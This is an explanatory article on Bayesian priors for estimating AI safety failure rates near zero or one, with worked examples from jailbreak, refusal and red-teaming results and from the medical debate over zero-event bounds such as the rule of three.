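# Choosing a prior for success rates near zero or one in AI safety evaluation

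## What does a safety score near zero or one estimate, and what does a prior add?

Developers test AI models for safety by giving them many prompts and counting how often they fail, such as by helping with a harmful request, complying with a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around the model's refusals) or stating a falsehood. They usually report the result as a percentage. Recent models fail close to 0% of the time on many of these tests, and the usual method for calculating a percentage's margin of error stops working near 0% or 100%.

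In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst chooses a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, before looking at the data. Combining the prior with the test results gives the posterior, the updated distribution for the failure rate. The common default priors all give nearly the same posterior when a model fails 400 of 1,000 tests, but the posterior can depend heavily on the prior when the model fails only two or none.

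Most published figures are success rates. A refusal rate of 99.5% is a failure rate of 0.5%, so the simplest approach is to count failures throughout and treat "near one" and "near zero" as the same problem.

### The scores that developers publish

The main public source is the system card, a document that a developer releases with a new model to describe its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports a typical refusal result. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. The share was 99.53% (± 0.08%) on the claude.ai website, where the model runs with Anthropic's standing instructions, and 94.67% (± 0.73%) without those instructions. Anthropic does not give the number of prompts or explain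 the ± alongside these rates.

For jailbreak resistance, Anthropic reports counts in the same card but no intervals. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI models, used its attacker program to try to extract answers from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries (ones with both legitimate and harmful uses). The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones.

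OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports uncertainty for only some results. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, the text says only that robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. For attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions, it gives 99.99%. The text includes no count or interval for either result. A score of 99.99% could come from one failure in 10,000 tests or ten in 100,000, but the larger test would be much stronger evidence.

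The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has safety scores at or near zero and one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test using requests for help evading screening. An early variant of the model, with its separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio leaves the detailed results to a technical report, and its summary doesn't give the number of requests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an average attack success rate of 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. Those attacks tried to recover the model's hidden reasoning, which is a different unwanted outcome from answering a harmful request.

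Factuality fits the pattern less well. In its summary, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 verbally with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on closed-book factual questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net accuracy, within error bars. Net accuracy combines three outcomes, so to get a failure rate, an evaluator has to count incorrect answers as failures and both correct answers and abstentions as non-failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar verbal comparison in its summary, with election-integrity results slightly below Opus 5's but within the margin of error.

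Academic benchmarks are smaller. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., March 2025) found that the common jailbreak datasets hold only 100 to 500 prompts, that some published evaluations use as few as 40 or 50, and that researchers rarely report uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI now attach error margins to many of their scores, but Anthropic's tables on harmful requests and child safety omit the margin whenever the score is exactly 0% or 100%.

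### The rate behind the score

An evaluator runs n tests and observes x failures. The observed share, x/n, describes only those n tests. The failure rate, θ, is the probability that a test of this kind ends in failure, and nobody observes it directly. Gray Swan's attacker succeeded on 2 of 100 dual-use queries, so the observed failure share is 2%. Another 100 queries of the same kind might have produced no successes, or five, even with the same θ.

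If every test has the same failure rate and the outcome of one test has no bearing on the next, the probability of exactly x failures follows the binomial formula:

P(x | θ) = C(n, x) · θˣ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to pick which x of the n tests fail. Beyer and colleagues apply this model to jailbreak benchmarks. For a language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the randomness comes from the choice of prompts, and θ is the failure rate on new prompts from the same source. They warn that most models choose their words partly at random, which adds noise, and that real users' prompts may not resemble the benchmark. The uncertainty about real-world behaviour is therefore larger than the binomial formula implies.

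θ therefore describes a model on a particular set of tests. As noted above, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on one kind of attack, but OpenAI reported a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations. Neither number measures Astra's robustness in general. OpenAI built its benchmark of challenging prompts around cases that existing models handled badly, and it warns that error rates on the benchmark do not represent average traffic. A prior cannot correct for the difference between the test prompts and average traffic.

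The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one test. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak evaluation, the attacker has a budget of several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of jailbreaking the model, the model would resist 100 attempts with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same behaviour could therefore score 99% if each attempt counts as a test, or 37% if each set of 100 attempts does.

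Trials are even harder to count in human red-teaming (attacks by hired testers). Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 in roughly 74 hours and got no working end-to-end exploit out of that model alone. The testers worked on particular tasks and adjusted their requests as they went, so the requests are steps in a smaller number of attempts. Recording the result as 0 failures in 6,500 independent trials would claim far more certainty than the exercise supports.

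Finally, x counts whatever the grader labels a failure, and Anthropic grades its harmful-request test conservatively on purpose.

### Why the standard error vanishes

The usual margin of error starts from the standard error, an estimate of how far the observed share typically falls from θ over repeated tests:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n), where p = x/n

The 95% interval is then p ± 1.96 × SE. The true standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), but θ is unknown, so the formula uses the observed share p instead. This substitution matters little when the share is near the middle of the scale. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 successes in 150 trials give a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points, which is a reasonable measure of the uncertainty.

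For 2 failures in 100, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/100) = 0.014, and the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. For 0 failures in 100, the standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The interval is the same for 0 failures in 5, as if five refusals in a row proved that a model never fails. Even 100 tests without a failure don't prove that, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of passing them all (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

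The bootstrap, a popular substitute, has the same defect. It redraws the observed results at random thousands of times and measures how much the share varies, but every redraw from 100 non-failures consists of 100 non-failures, so the share never varies.

Both problems appear in Anthropic's child-safety results. Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%) without the claude.ai instructions, a range that extends to 100.05%. Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 100% on the same test, and Anthropic reports no margin for them, perhaps because it came out as zero. A reader can't tell from the table whether a score of 100% came from fifty prompts or five thousand.

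A reader can also solve the formula for n, the number of responses. If the ± 0.08% on the refusal score of 99.53% were 1.96 standard errors, n would be 1.96² × 0.9953 × 0.0047/0.0008², or about 28,000. The same calculation for the score of 94.67% (± 0.73%) gives about 3,600. Both scores come from the same evaluation of the same model, so either the number of responses differed greatly between the two settings or Anthropic computed the margin in some other way, and readers would need the actual n to tell which.

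In September 2026, OpenAI cautioned with its alignment results that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. That is correct, but it doesn't tell an analyst how much 100 or 10,000 clean tests do establish. To work that out, the analyst needs a method that gives a usable answer when there are no observed failures (x = 0).

### How a Beta prior works

Bayes' theorem makes the posterior proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data. For a failure rate the convenient prior is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix its shape, and its density is proportional to

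θᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

Multiply this by the binomial formula. The factor C(n, x) does not depend on θ and drops out, and the exponents add:

θᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ × θˣ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ = θᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹ · (1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹

The right-hand side has the same form as the prior, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior. The analyst adds the observed failures to a and the non-failures to b, which is why people describe a as a count of imagined failures and b as a count of imagined non-failures. These counts need not be whole numbers.

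Updating in batches gives the same result as updating all at once. With a Beta(1, 1) prior on the failure rate, 2 failures in 100 tests give a Beta(3, 99) posterior. If that posterior is the prior for a second batch of 100 tests with 1 failure, the new posterior is Beta(4, 198), the same as for 3 failures in 200 tests.

Evaluators mostly pick from three defaults:

- The uniform prior, or Bayes-Laplace prior, is Beta(1, 1). It adds one imagined failure and one imagined non-failure.
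- The Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). It adds half of each. The statistician Harold Jeffreys derived it from a mathematical rule, without reference to anyone's opinion about a particular rate.
- The Haldane prior is Beta(0, 0) and adds nothing. Since a Beta distribution needs two positive numbers, this is a limiting case and not a proper distribution: the area under its curve is infinite.

The mean of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of the two, so the posterior mean is

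(x + a)/(n + a + b)

This estimate is a weighted average of the observed share, x/n, and the mean of the prior, a/(a + b). The prior's weight is (a + b)/(n + a + b). For the uniform prior and 100 tests, that weight is 2/102, or about 2%. Because the uniform prior has a mean of 50%, it contributes about one percentage point of the estimate. If the model failed 40 of the 100 tests, the prior would move the estimate from 40% to 40.2%, a negligible change. If it failed 2, the prior would move the estimate from 2% to 2.9%, an increase of nearly half.

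### Two failures in 100

Gray Swan's dual-use queries can serve as the worked example if we assume they behave like 100 independent tests with the same failure rate. The data add 2 to the first number and 98 to the second.

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that θ is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(3, 99) | 3/102 = 2.94% | 0.62% to 6.97% | 11.4% |
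| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(2.5, 98.5) | 2.5/101 = 2.48% | 0.42% to 6.26% | 7.0% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | Beta(2, 98) | 2/100 = 2.00% | 0.25% to 5.50% | 3.9% |

A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. Each interval in the table leaves 2.5% of that probability below its lower end and 2.5% above its upper end, so the failure rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the prior and the binomial model. All three intervals stay above zero, unlike the standard-error interval for the same data, and they extend further above the observed 2% than below it, as they should for a rate so close to zero.

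A developer might use the last column to decide whether to release a model, for example by requiring that the probability of a failure rate above 5% be below 10%. On the same data, Fable 5.1 would pass under the Jeffreys and Haldane priors but fail under the uniform prior, even though none of these priors contains any information about the model.

More tests reduce the prior's proportional effect on the estimated failure rate only if they produce more failures. With 20 failures in 1,000 tests, the uniform prior moves the estimate from 2% to 2.1%. With 2 failures in 10,000, it moves the estimate from 0.02% to 0.03%, a 50% increase. For x failures in a large number of tests n, the uniform prior multiplies the estimate by roughly (x + 1)/x and the Jeffreys prior by roughly (x + 1/2)/x. The shift in percentage points shrinks as n grows, but whether a shift of 0.01 percentage points matters depends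 on how many people use the model and how bad one failure is.

Credible intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals, which come from a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests. Beyer and colleagues confuse the two when they derive the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, from a uniform prior. The Clopper-Pearson method takes its lower end from Beta(x, n − x + 1) and its upper end from Beta(x + 1, n − x), while a uniform prior gives the single posterior Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). In their example of 75 in 150, the error is harmless because the two intervals differ by about 0.4 of a percentage point at each end. For 2 in 100, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.24% to 7.04%, and its lower end is well under half the 0.62% that the uniform prior gives.

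The Haldane prior gives a proper posterior only when the data include at least one failure and one non-failure, although it looks like the neutral choice in the table because its posterior mean equals the observed share. For Gray Swan's 100 harmful queries, where the attacker never succeeded, the posterior is Beta(0, 100). Like the prior, this is not a proper distribution, so it has no credible interval.

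## How much does the prior matter when no failure has been seen?

Gray Swan's attacker got no useful answer from Fable 5.1 on any of its 100 harmful queries. Suppose an evaluator treats those queries as independent tests and wants a 95% upper credible bound on the failure rate. A uniform prior gives a bound of 2.9%, and a Jeffreys prior gives 1.9%. If the attacker had tried 100,000 queries without success, both bounds would be about a thousand times lower, but the uniform bound would still be more than 50% higher than the Jeffreys bound.

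### The posterior after a clean run

With x = 0, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior, whose density is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹

If the failure rate has a Beta(a, b) prior and n tests produce no failures, the posterior mean is a/(n + a + b). For 100 clean tests this is 1/102, or 0.98%, under the uniform prior and 0.5/101, or 0.50%, under the Jeffreys prior.

A simpler form holds for large n. Let λ = nθ, the number of failures to expect in n tests. Replacing θ with λ/n turns the second factor into (1 − λ/n)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches exp(−λ) as n grows. The density of λ is then proportional to

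λᵃ⁻¹ · exp(−λ)

This is a Gamma distribution with shape a, a curve on the positive numbers whose mean is a. It doesn't contain n, so the posterior for λ is nearly the same after 1,000 clean tests as after a million. It doesn't contain b either, provided b is small compared with n, because a few imagined non-failures hardly matter next to thousands of real ones. The choice of a still matters because the prior's imagined failures are the only failures in the calculation.

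When no failure has been seen, more data therefore reduces the absolute difference between the estimates from two priors, but barely changes their ratio. Ghaderinezhad and Ley (2018), in *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics*, found that the distance between the posteriors that the Haldane prior and any other Beta prior produce from the same data shrinks in proportion to 1/n. After a clean run, the estimates also shrink in proportion to 1/n, so their ratio stays nearly constant. The uniform prior's posterior mean is 1.98 times the Jeffreys mean after 100 clean tests and 2.00 times after 1,000.

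The Haldane prior has a = 0, so its posterior density behaves like 1/θ near zero. The area under this density is infinite below any positive cut-off, even one in a billion, and finite above it, so no rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution.

Choosing a prior close to Haldane's doesn't help much. Beta(0.01, 0.01) is a proper distribution, but after 100 tests without a failure it gives an upper 95% bound of about 0.0034%, or one failure in 30,000. 100 tests are far too few to justify a bound that low. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, makes the same objection with a single test. Under a Beta(a, a) prior with a small enough a, one test without a failure makes the analyst almost certain that the failure rate is below any threshold chosen in advance, however small.

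### The rule of three

The best-known bound for a clean run needs no prior. If the failure rate is θ, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The exact frequentist bound (the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit) is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n

Rounding up gives the rule of three, which says that after n tests without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that surgeons use the rule to check published complication rates of zero when n is above 30.

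The uniform prior gives almost the same number. Its posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), so the probability that the rate is above θ is (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 5% gives the exact formula with n + 1 in place of n, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra test without a failure. Unlike the exact bound, the Bayesian bound is a value that the rate lies below with 95% probability.

For the Jeffreys prior, λ follows a Gamma distribution with shape 1/2, which is the distribution of half the square of a standard normal variable. A standard normal variable lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with 95% probability, so half its square lies below 1.96²/2 ≈ 1.92 with the same probability. The Jeffreys counterpart of the rule of three is therefore 1.92/n.

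| Method | Posterior mean, n = 100 | Upper 95% bound, n = 100 | Posterior mean, n = 1,000 | Upper 95% bound, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.98% | 2.92% | 0.100% | 0.299% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.50% | 1.90% | 0.050% | 0.192% |
| Exact frequentist | none | 2.95% | none | 0.299% |
| Rule of three | none | 3.00% | none | 0.300% |

With ten times as many tests and still no failures, the gap between the uniform and Jeffreys bounds shrinks from 1.02 percentage points to 0.11, but the ratio between them barely changes, going from 1.54 to 1.56.

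These bounds are all one-sided, with the whole 5% above the bound. An interval that leaves 2.5% at each end has a higher upper limit, about 3.69/n under the uniform prior and 2.51/n under the Jeffreys prior. Its lower limit is slightly above zero, so it excludes the lowest rates even though a clean run is no evidence against them. The one-sided bound is the better summary here, but an evaluator who writes "95%" should state whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

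### How many clean tests a target needs

An evaluator can also start from a target failure rate and solve for the number of trials, n. With no failures, n must be about 3 divided by the target under the exact method, and about 1.92 divided by the target under the Jeffreys prior.

| Target failure rate | Clean tests needed, exact method | Clean tests needed, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 191 |
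| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1,920 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 19,200 |

The uniform prior requires one fewer test than the exact method. With the Jeffreys prior, a developer can make the same claim with 36% fewer tests, which is a good reason to fix the prior before testing begins.

Most academic benchmarks are far too small for the stricter targets. Beyer and colleagues found that common jailbreak datasets range up to 500 prompts. If a model has no failures on 500 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.60% by the exact method and 0.38% under the Jeffreys prior, so neither supports a claim that the rate is 0.1% or lower. Some published evaluations use 40 prompts, for which the bounds are 7.2% and 4.7%. To support a score of 99.99%, a developer would need nearly 30,000 independent tests without a failure by the exact method, or about 19,200 under the Jeffreys prior.

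A model that meets the target can still easily fail at least one test. Suppose the target is a failure rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 0.05%. The chance that the model completes 2,995 tests without a failure is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or about 22%. For the 1,920 tests that the Jeffreys prior requires, the chance is about 38%. An evaluator who plans for zero failures should therefore also plan what to do if a failure occurs.

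Some users have also misread the 3 in the rule of three as a ceiling on the number of failures in the next n tests. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that it limits the expected number of failures, and the actual number varies around the expected number. Under the uniform prior, for large n, the probability of at most k failures in the next n tests is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹. This is 93.75% for three failures and 96.9% for four, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a rule of four for future counts.

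Setting k = 0 in that formula gives 50%, so an evaluator with a uniform prior who has seen 10,000 clean tests should think it as likely as not that the next 10,000 will include a failure. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean is √(1/2), or about 71%. Evaluators who have no intuition for the difference between Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1/2, 1/2) may find it easier to choose between these two predictions.

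### The dispute over zero events

Statisticians have argued about this case for decades, mostly with medical examples. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the standard one in 1983. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk is at most 3/167, or 1.8%. This bound is correct, but it is twelve times the old agent's known risk, so it gives a radiologist little help in choosing between the two.

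Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use the same example to argue against default priors altogether. They vary a in a Beta(a, a) prior from 1 down towards 0. This range includes the uniform and Jeffreys priors and approaches Haldane's. As a shrinks, the upper 95% bound for the new agent falls from 1.8% towards zero. They argue that if reasonable defaults disagree this much, nobody can call the result objective. They add that every symmetric prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which no one would believe about a contrast agent.

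Their alternative is an informed prior, which expresses what someone knows about the system under test. They suppose an analyst expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a mean risk of 0.15%, and is 95% sure its risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgments. Updating on the 167 patients gives a posterior mean of 0.022% and an upper 95% bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

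Most of that reduction comes from a feature of the prior that the analyst never chose. The 28 imagined patients add little to the 167 real ones, but the 0.042 imagined reactions matter much more, because a controls the estimate after a clean run and 0.042 is close to the zero in Haldane's prior. Kerman tried a similar construction, with a mean of 0.143% and a 95% point five times the mean, and found two priors that fit: Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4). After 100 clean tests, the posterior means would be 0.032% and 0.087%. These estimates differ by a factor of 2.7, and an analyst who had specified only the mean and the 95% point would have no grounds for choosing between them.

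Winkler and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on any particular informed prior. A high estimate of a failure rate can be reckless when it is used in another calculation, even though it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000, and the test detected 99.9% of cases. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000, or 0.023%, for the test's false-positive rate. Using that figure in Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 1.7% that Casey had the disorder (the paper prints 1.8%).

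Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate, based on medical advice and information about the test. The posterior mean is then 1/14,000, which raises Casey's probability of having the disorder to 5.3%. The "conservative" bound had understated that probability by a factor of three. The same could happen with a monitor that watches an AI system for misuse and has never raised a false alarm in testing. If its operators use the upper bound for its false-alarm rate, they will take its first alarm less seriously than they should. Winkler and colleagues recommend the posterior mean for predicting a single result and the full posterior for other decisions.

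Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen have defended the uniform prior in several papers. In *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), they criticised priors with a or b below 1. According to Kerman, they showed by example that such priors can affect the posterior too strongly, especially when a or b is close to zero. When a is below 1, the prior density rises without limit as θ approaches zero, so the prior adds weight to the same very low rates that a run with no failures supports. In their 2009 article, they added that among the common default priors only the uniform prior and one by the statistician Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three, which they counted in the uniform prior's favour. In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024), they proposed a prior that gives some probability to a rate of exactly zero.

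Agreement with the rule of three is a weak argument for the uniform prior unless the reader already accepts that rule. Kerman, a statistician at the drug company Novartis, calls the rule a convention and disputes the uniform prior's reputation for caution. Among Beta(a, a) priors with a no greater than 1, the uniform prior gives the highest bound because it pulls the estimate most strongly towards 50%. By that standard Beta(2, 2) would be more cautious, but almost nobody recommends it for rare events.

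Kerman's own default is Beta(1/3, 1/3), which he calls neutral. He wants the posterior to put about half its probability on either side of the observed share. The median of a Beta(a, b) distribution is roughly (a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3), so after x failures in n tests a Beta(a, a) prior gives a posterior median of about

(x + a − 1/3)/(n + 2a − 2/3)

With a = 1/3, which is Kerman's prior, the posterior median is approximately x/n, the observed failure rate. For one failure in 40 tests, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds the observed 2.5% is 50.8% under Kerman's prior, 37.3% under Haldane's, 57.0% under Jeffreys's and 72.6% under the uniform prior.

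The criterion that singles out 1/3 does not apply when no failure has been seen, because the whole posterior then lies above the observed share of zero under every proper Beta prior. Kerman acknowledges this, and for zero failures in n tests he asks only that the probability of a rate below 1/n be closer to 1 than to 0.5. For large n, that probability is 90% under his prior, 84% under the Jeffreys prior and 63% under the uniform prior. The upper 95% bound under his prior is 1.47/n, which he rounds to a "rule of three halves". A developer could use this bound to claim a rate below 0.1% after about 1,470 tests without a failure, about half as many as the exact method requires, but the argument for the prior comes from cases with at least one failure.

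Kerman also overstates the problem when he says that the posterior quantiles after zero events are "essentially arbitrary" without an informed prior. The data cannot show that the rate is above zero, but they count against high rates. A model with a 5% failure rate would pass 100 tests in a row only 0.6% of the time, and after such a result the uniform, Jeffreys and neutral priors all give upper bounds well below 5%. The priors differ in how they spread the remaining probability between zero and a few multiples of 1/n, where the test was too short to distinguish the rates.

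On the larger question, Kerman mostly agrees with Winkler and colleagues. He defends a symmetric default for an analyst who has no idea how large the rate is, but says that confident statements after zero events need an informed prior. Other fields have not settled on a default either. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical solution for a detector that has counted nothing, and compared several uniform and reference priors (default priors derived from formal rules).

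For safety evaluation, the choice among default priors matters less than the decision to use an informed prior. The uniform, Jeffreys and neutral bounds are 3/n, 1.92/n and 1.47/n, so the highest is about twice the lowest. The informed prior for the contrast agent lowered the bound by a factor of 16. An informed prior also needs more explanation, because its effect is larger and readers cannot reconstruct it from the counts. If a developer publishes n and x, anyone can recompute the default bounds.

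### What one or two failures change

Observed failures add to the imagined failures in the prior. For large n and a small number of failures x, the posterior for λ is a Gamma distribution with shape a + x, so the relative difference between the estimates from a = 1 and a = 1/2 falls quickly as x increases.

| Failures | Upper 95% bound, uniform | Upper 95% bound, Jeffreys | Ratio of bounds | Ratio of posterior means |
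|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.92/n | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 3.91/n | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 5.54/n | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 16.34/n | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The first failure brings the two priors' upper bounds closer together than any later failure does. It also makes the Haldane prior usable. With one failure, the Haldane posterior for λ has shape 1, the same as the uniform posterior with no failures, so its upper bound is 3.00/n. The uniform bound is 58% higher than the Haldane bound after one failure and 33% higher after two.

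A first failure also moves the estimate sharply. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook (2023) notes that the observed failure rate jumps from 0 to 1/n, and he calculates that the 95% interval widens by about 50%, from (0, 3/n) to (0.1/n, 4.7/n). He uses the one-sided rule of three before the failure and a two-sided Jeffreys interval after it. If both are two-sided Jeffreys intervals, the upper bound rises 86%, from 2.51/n to 4.67/n. The Jeffreys prior gives a smaller upper bound than the rule of three when no failure has been seen, so an evaluator who uses it has to raise the bound more after the first failure.

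The choice of prior also has less effect on the required number of tests after a failure. To show a failure rate below 0.1% with one failure allowed, the exact method needs about 4,740 tests and the Jeffreys prior about 3,900. That is about 18% fewer, compared with 36% fewer when no failures are seen.

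## Does the Jeffreys prior state a belief that anyone holds?

After a test run with no failures, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper bound 36% lower than the uniform prior does, so a developer who uses it should be able to justify it. Analysts often justify a prior by arguing that it describes what they know about the system. Harold Jeffreys's rule derives the prior from the design of the test alone, without using any such knowledge. For a fixed number of yes-or-no tests, the result is a U-shaped curve that treats a model that almost always fails as just as probable as one that almost never fails.

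### How the rule works

The rule starts from the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a test can pin down θ. For a single test, let x be 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithm of the probability of the result is

ln P(x | θ) = x ln θ + (1 − x) ln(1 − θ)

and its slope with respect to θ is

x/θ − (1 − x)/(1 − θ) = (x − θ)/(θ(1 − θ))

The Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. The average of (x − θ)² is the variance of one yes-or-no result, which is θ(1 − θ), so

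I(θ) = θ(1 − θ)/(θ(1 − θ))² = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

For n tests the information is n times as large. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the information. The n is then only a constant factor, which leaves

1/√(θ(1 − θ)) = θ^(−1/2) · (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior.

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the information from n tests, which equals one divided by the true standard error, √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The prior is therefore densest where the standard error is smallest. With 1,000 tests, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points at a rate of 50% and 0.31 points at a rate of 1%. The same tests separate 1% from 2% much better than 50% from 51%, and the prior is about five times as dense at 1% as at 50%.

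Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives the same result on any scale. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, trace his rejection of Haldane's prior to this demand for consistency. The odds of failure, φ = θ/(1 − θ), are a simple example. An analyst who works with odds has θ = φ/(1 + φ), and the slope of θ with respect to φ is 1/(1 + φ)². Fisher information changes scale by the square of that slope:

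I(φ) = ((1 + φ)²/φ) · (1/(1 + φ)⁴) = 1/(φ(1 + φ)²)

Its square root is 1/(√φ · (1 + φ)). If the analyst instead takes the Jeffreys density for the rate and converts it to odds by multiplying by the slope, the result is the same:

((1 + φ)/√φ) · (1/(1 + φ)²) = 1/(√φ · (1 + φ))

Two analysts who apply the Jeffreys rule, one to the failure rate and the other to the odds of failure, get equivalent priors. Both assign a probability of 6.4% to a failure rate below 1%, or equivalently, to odds of failure below 1 to 99.

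*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (Brümmer, 2011) points out that all three common default priors are flat on some scale. The uniform prior is flat in the rate θ, Haldane's is flat in the logarithm of the odds, and Jeffreys's is flat in the arcsine of 2θ − 1. An analyst who wants to "treat all values equally" therefore still has to pick the scale. Brümmer chooses a prior for his DNA example by comparing how each one affects the final answer.

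### The prior depends on the test

Jeffreys's rule is invariant to changes of scale, but it can give a very different prior if the evaluator collects different data about the same model.

Suppose that in a multi-turn jailbreak evaluation like OpenAI's, the attacker has 100 independent attempts per session, each with probability θ of working, and the evaluator records only whether any of them worked. Jeffreys' rule then gives a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior to the session-level rate, 1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. When θ is 1%, the session-level rate is 63.4%, so the prior probability that θ is below 1% is 59%. If the evaluator logs every attempt instead, the rule gives the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior to θ itself, and that probability is 6.4%. A person's belief about the model should not change that much because of how the evaluator keeps records.

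The rule also depends on when testing stops. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show that if the number of tests N is not fixed in advance, the information from the whole experiment is the information from one test multiplied by the expected number of tests, E(N). A red team that tests until it has r failures needs r/θ tests on average, so the Jeffreys prior becomes proportional to

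√(r/θ) · 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) ∝ 1/(θ√(1 − θ))

This is the limit Beta(0, 1/2). Like Haldane's prior, it is improper, but the posterior is always proper because the team keeps testing until it has at least one failure.

Suppose a red team stops at its first successful jailbreak, on attempt 100. The Jeffreys prior for that stopping rule gives a posterior of Beta(1, 99.5), with a mean of 1.00% and an upper 95% bound of 2.97%. If the team had planned exactly 100 attempts and one had worked, the Jeffreys posterior would be Beta(1.5, 99.5), with a mean of 1.49% and a bound of 3.84%. The uniform prior gives a posterior of Beta(2, 100) in both cases.

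A team with a limited budget might stop at the first success or after n attempts, whichever comes first. The expected number of attempts is then (1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ)/θ, and Jeffreys's rule gives a density proportional to

√(1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ)/(θ√(1 − θ))

If no attack works, the upper 95% bound for large n is about 1.61/n. For a team that had planned n attempts regardless of the results, it is 1.92/n. Both teams made the same attempts and saw the same results, but the first can report a bound 16% lower because of what it would have done if an attack had succeeded. An evaluator who uses the Jeffreys prior therefore has to publish the stopping rule along with n and x.

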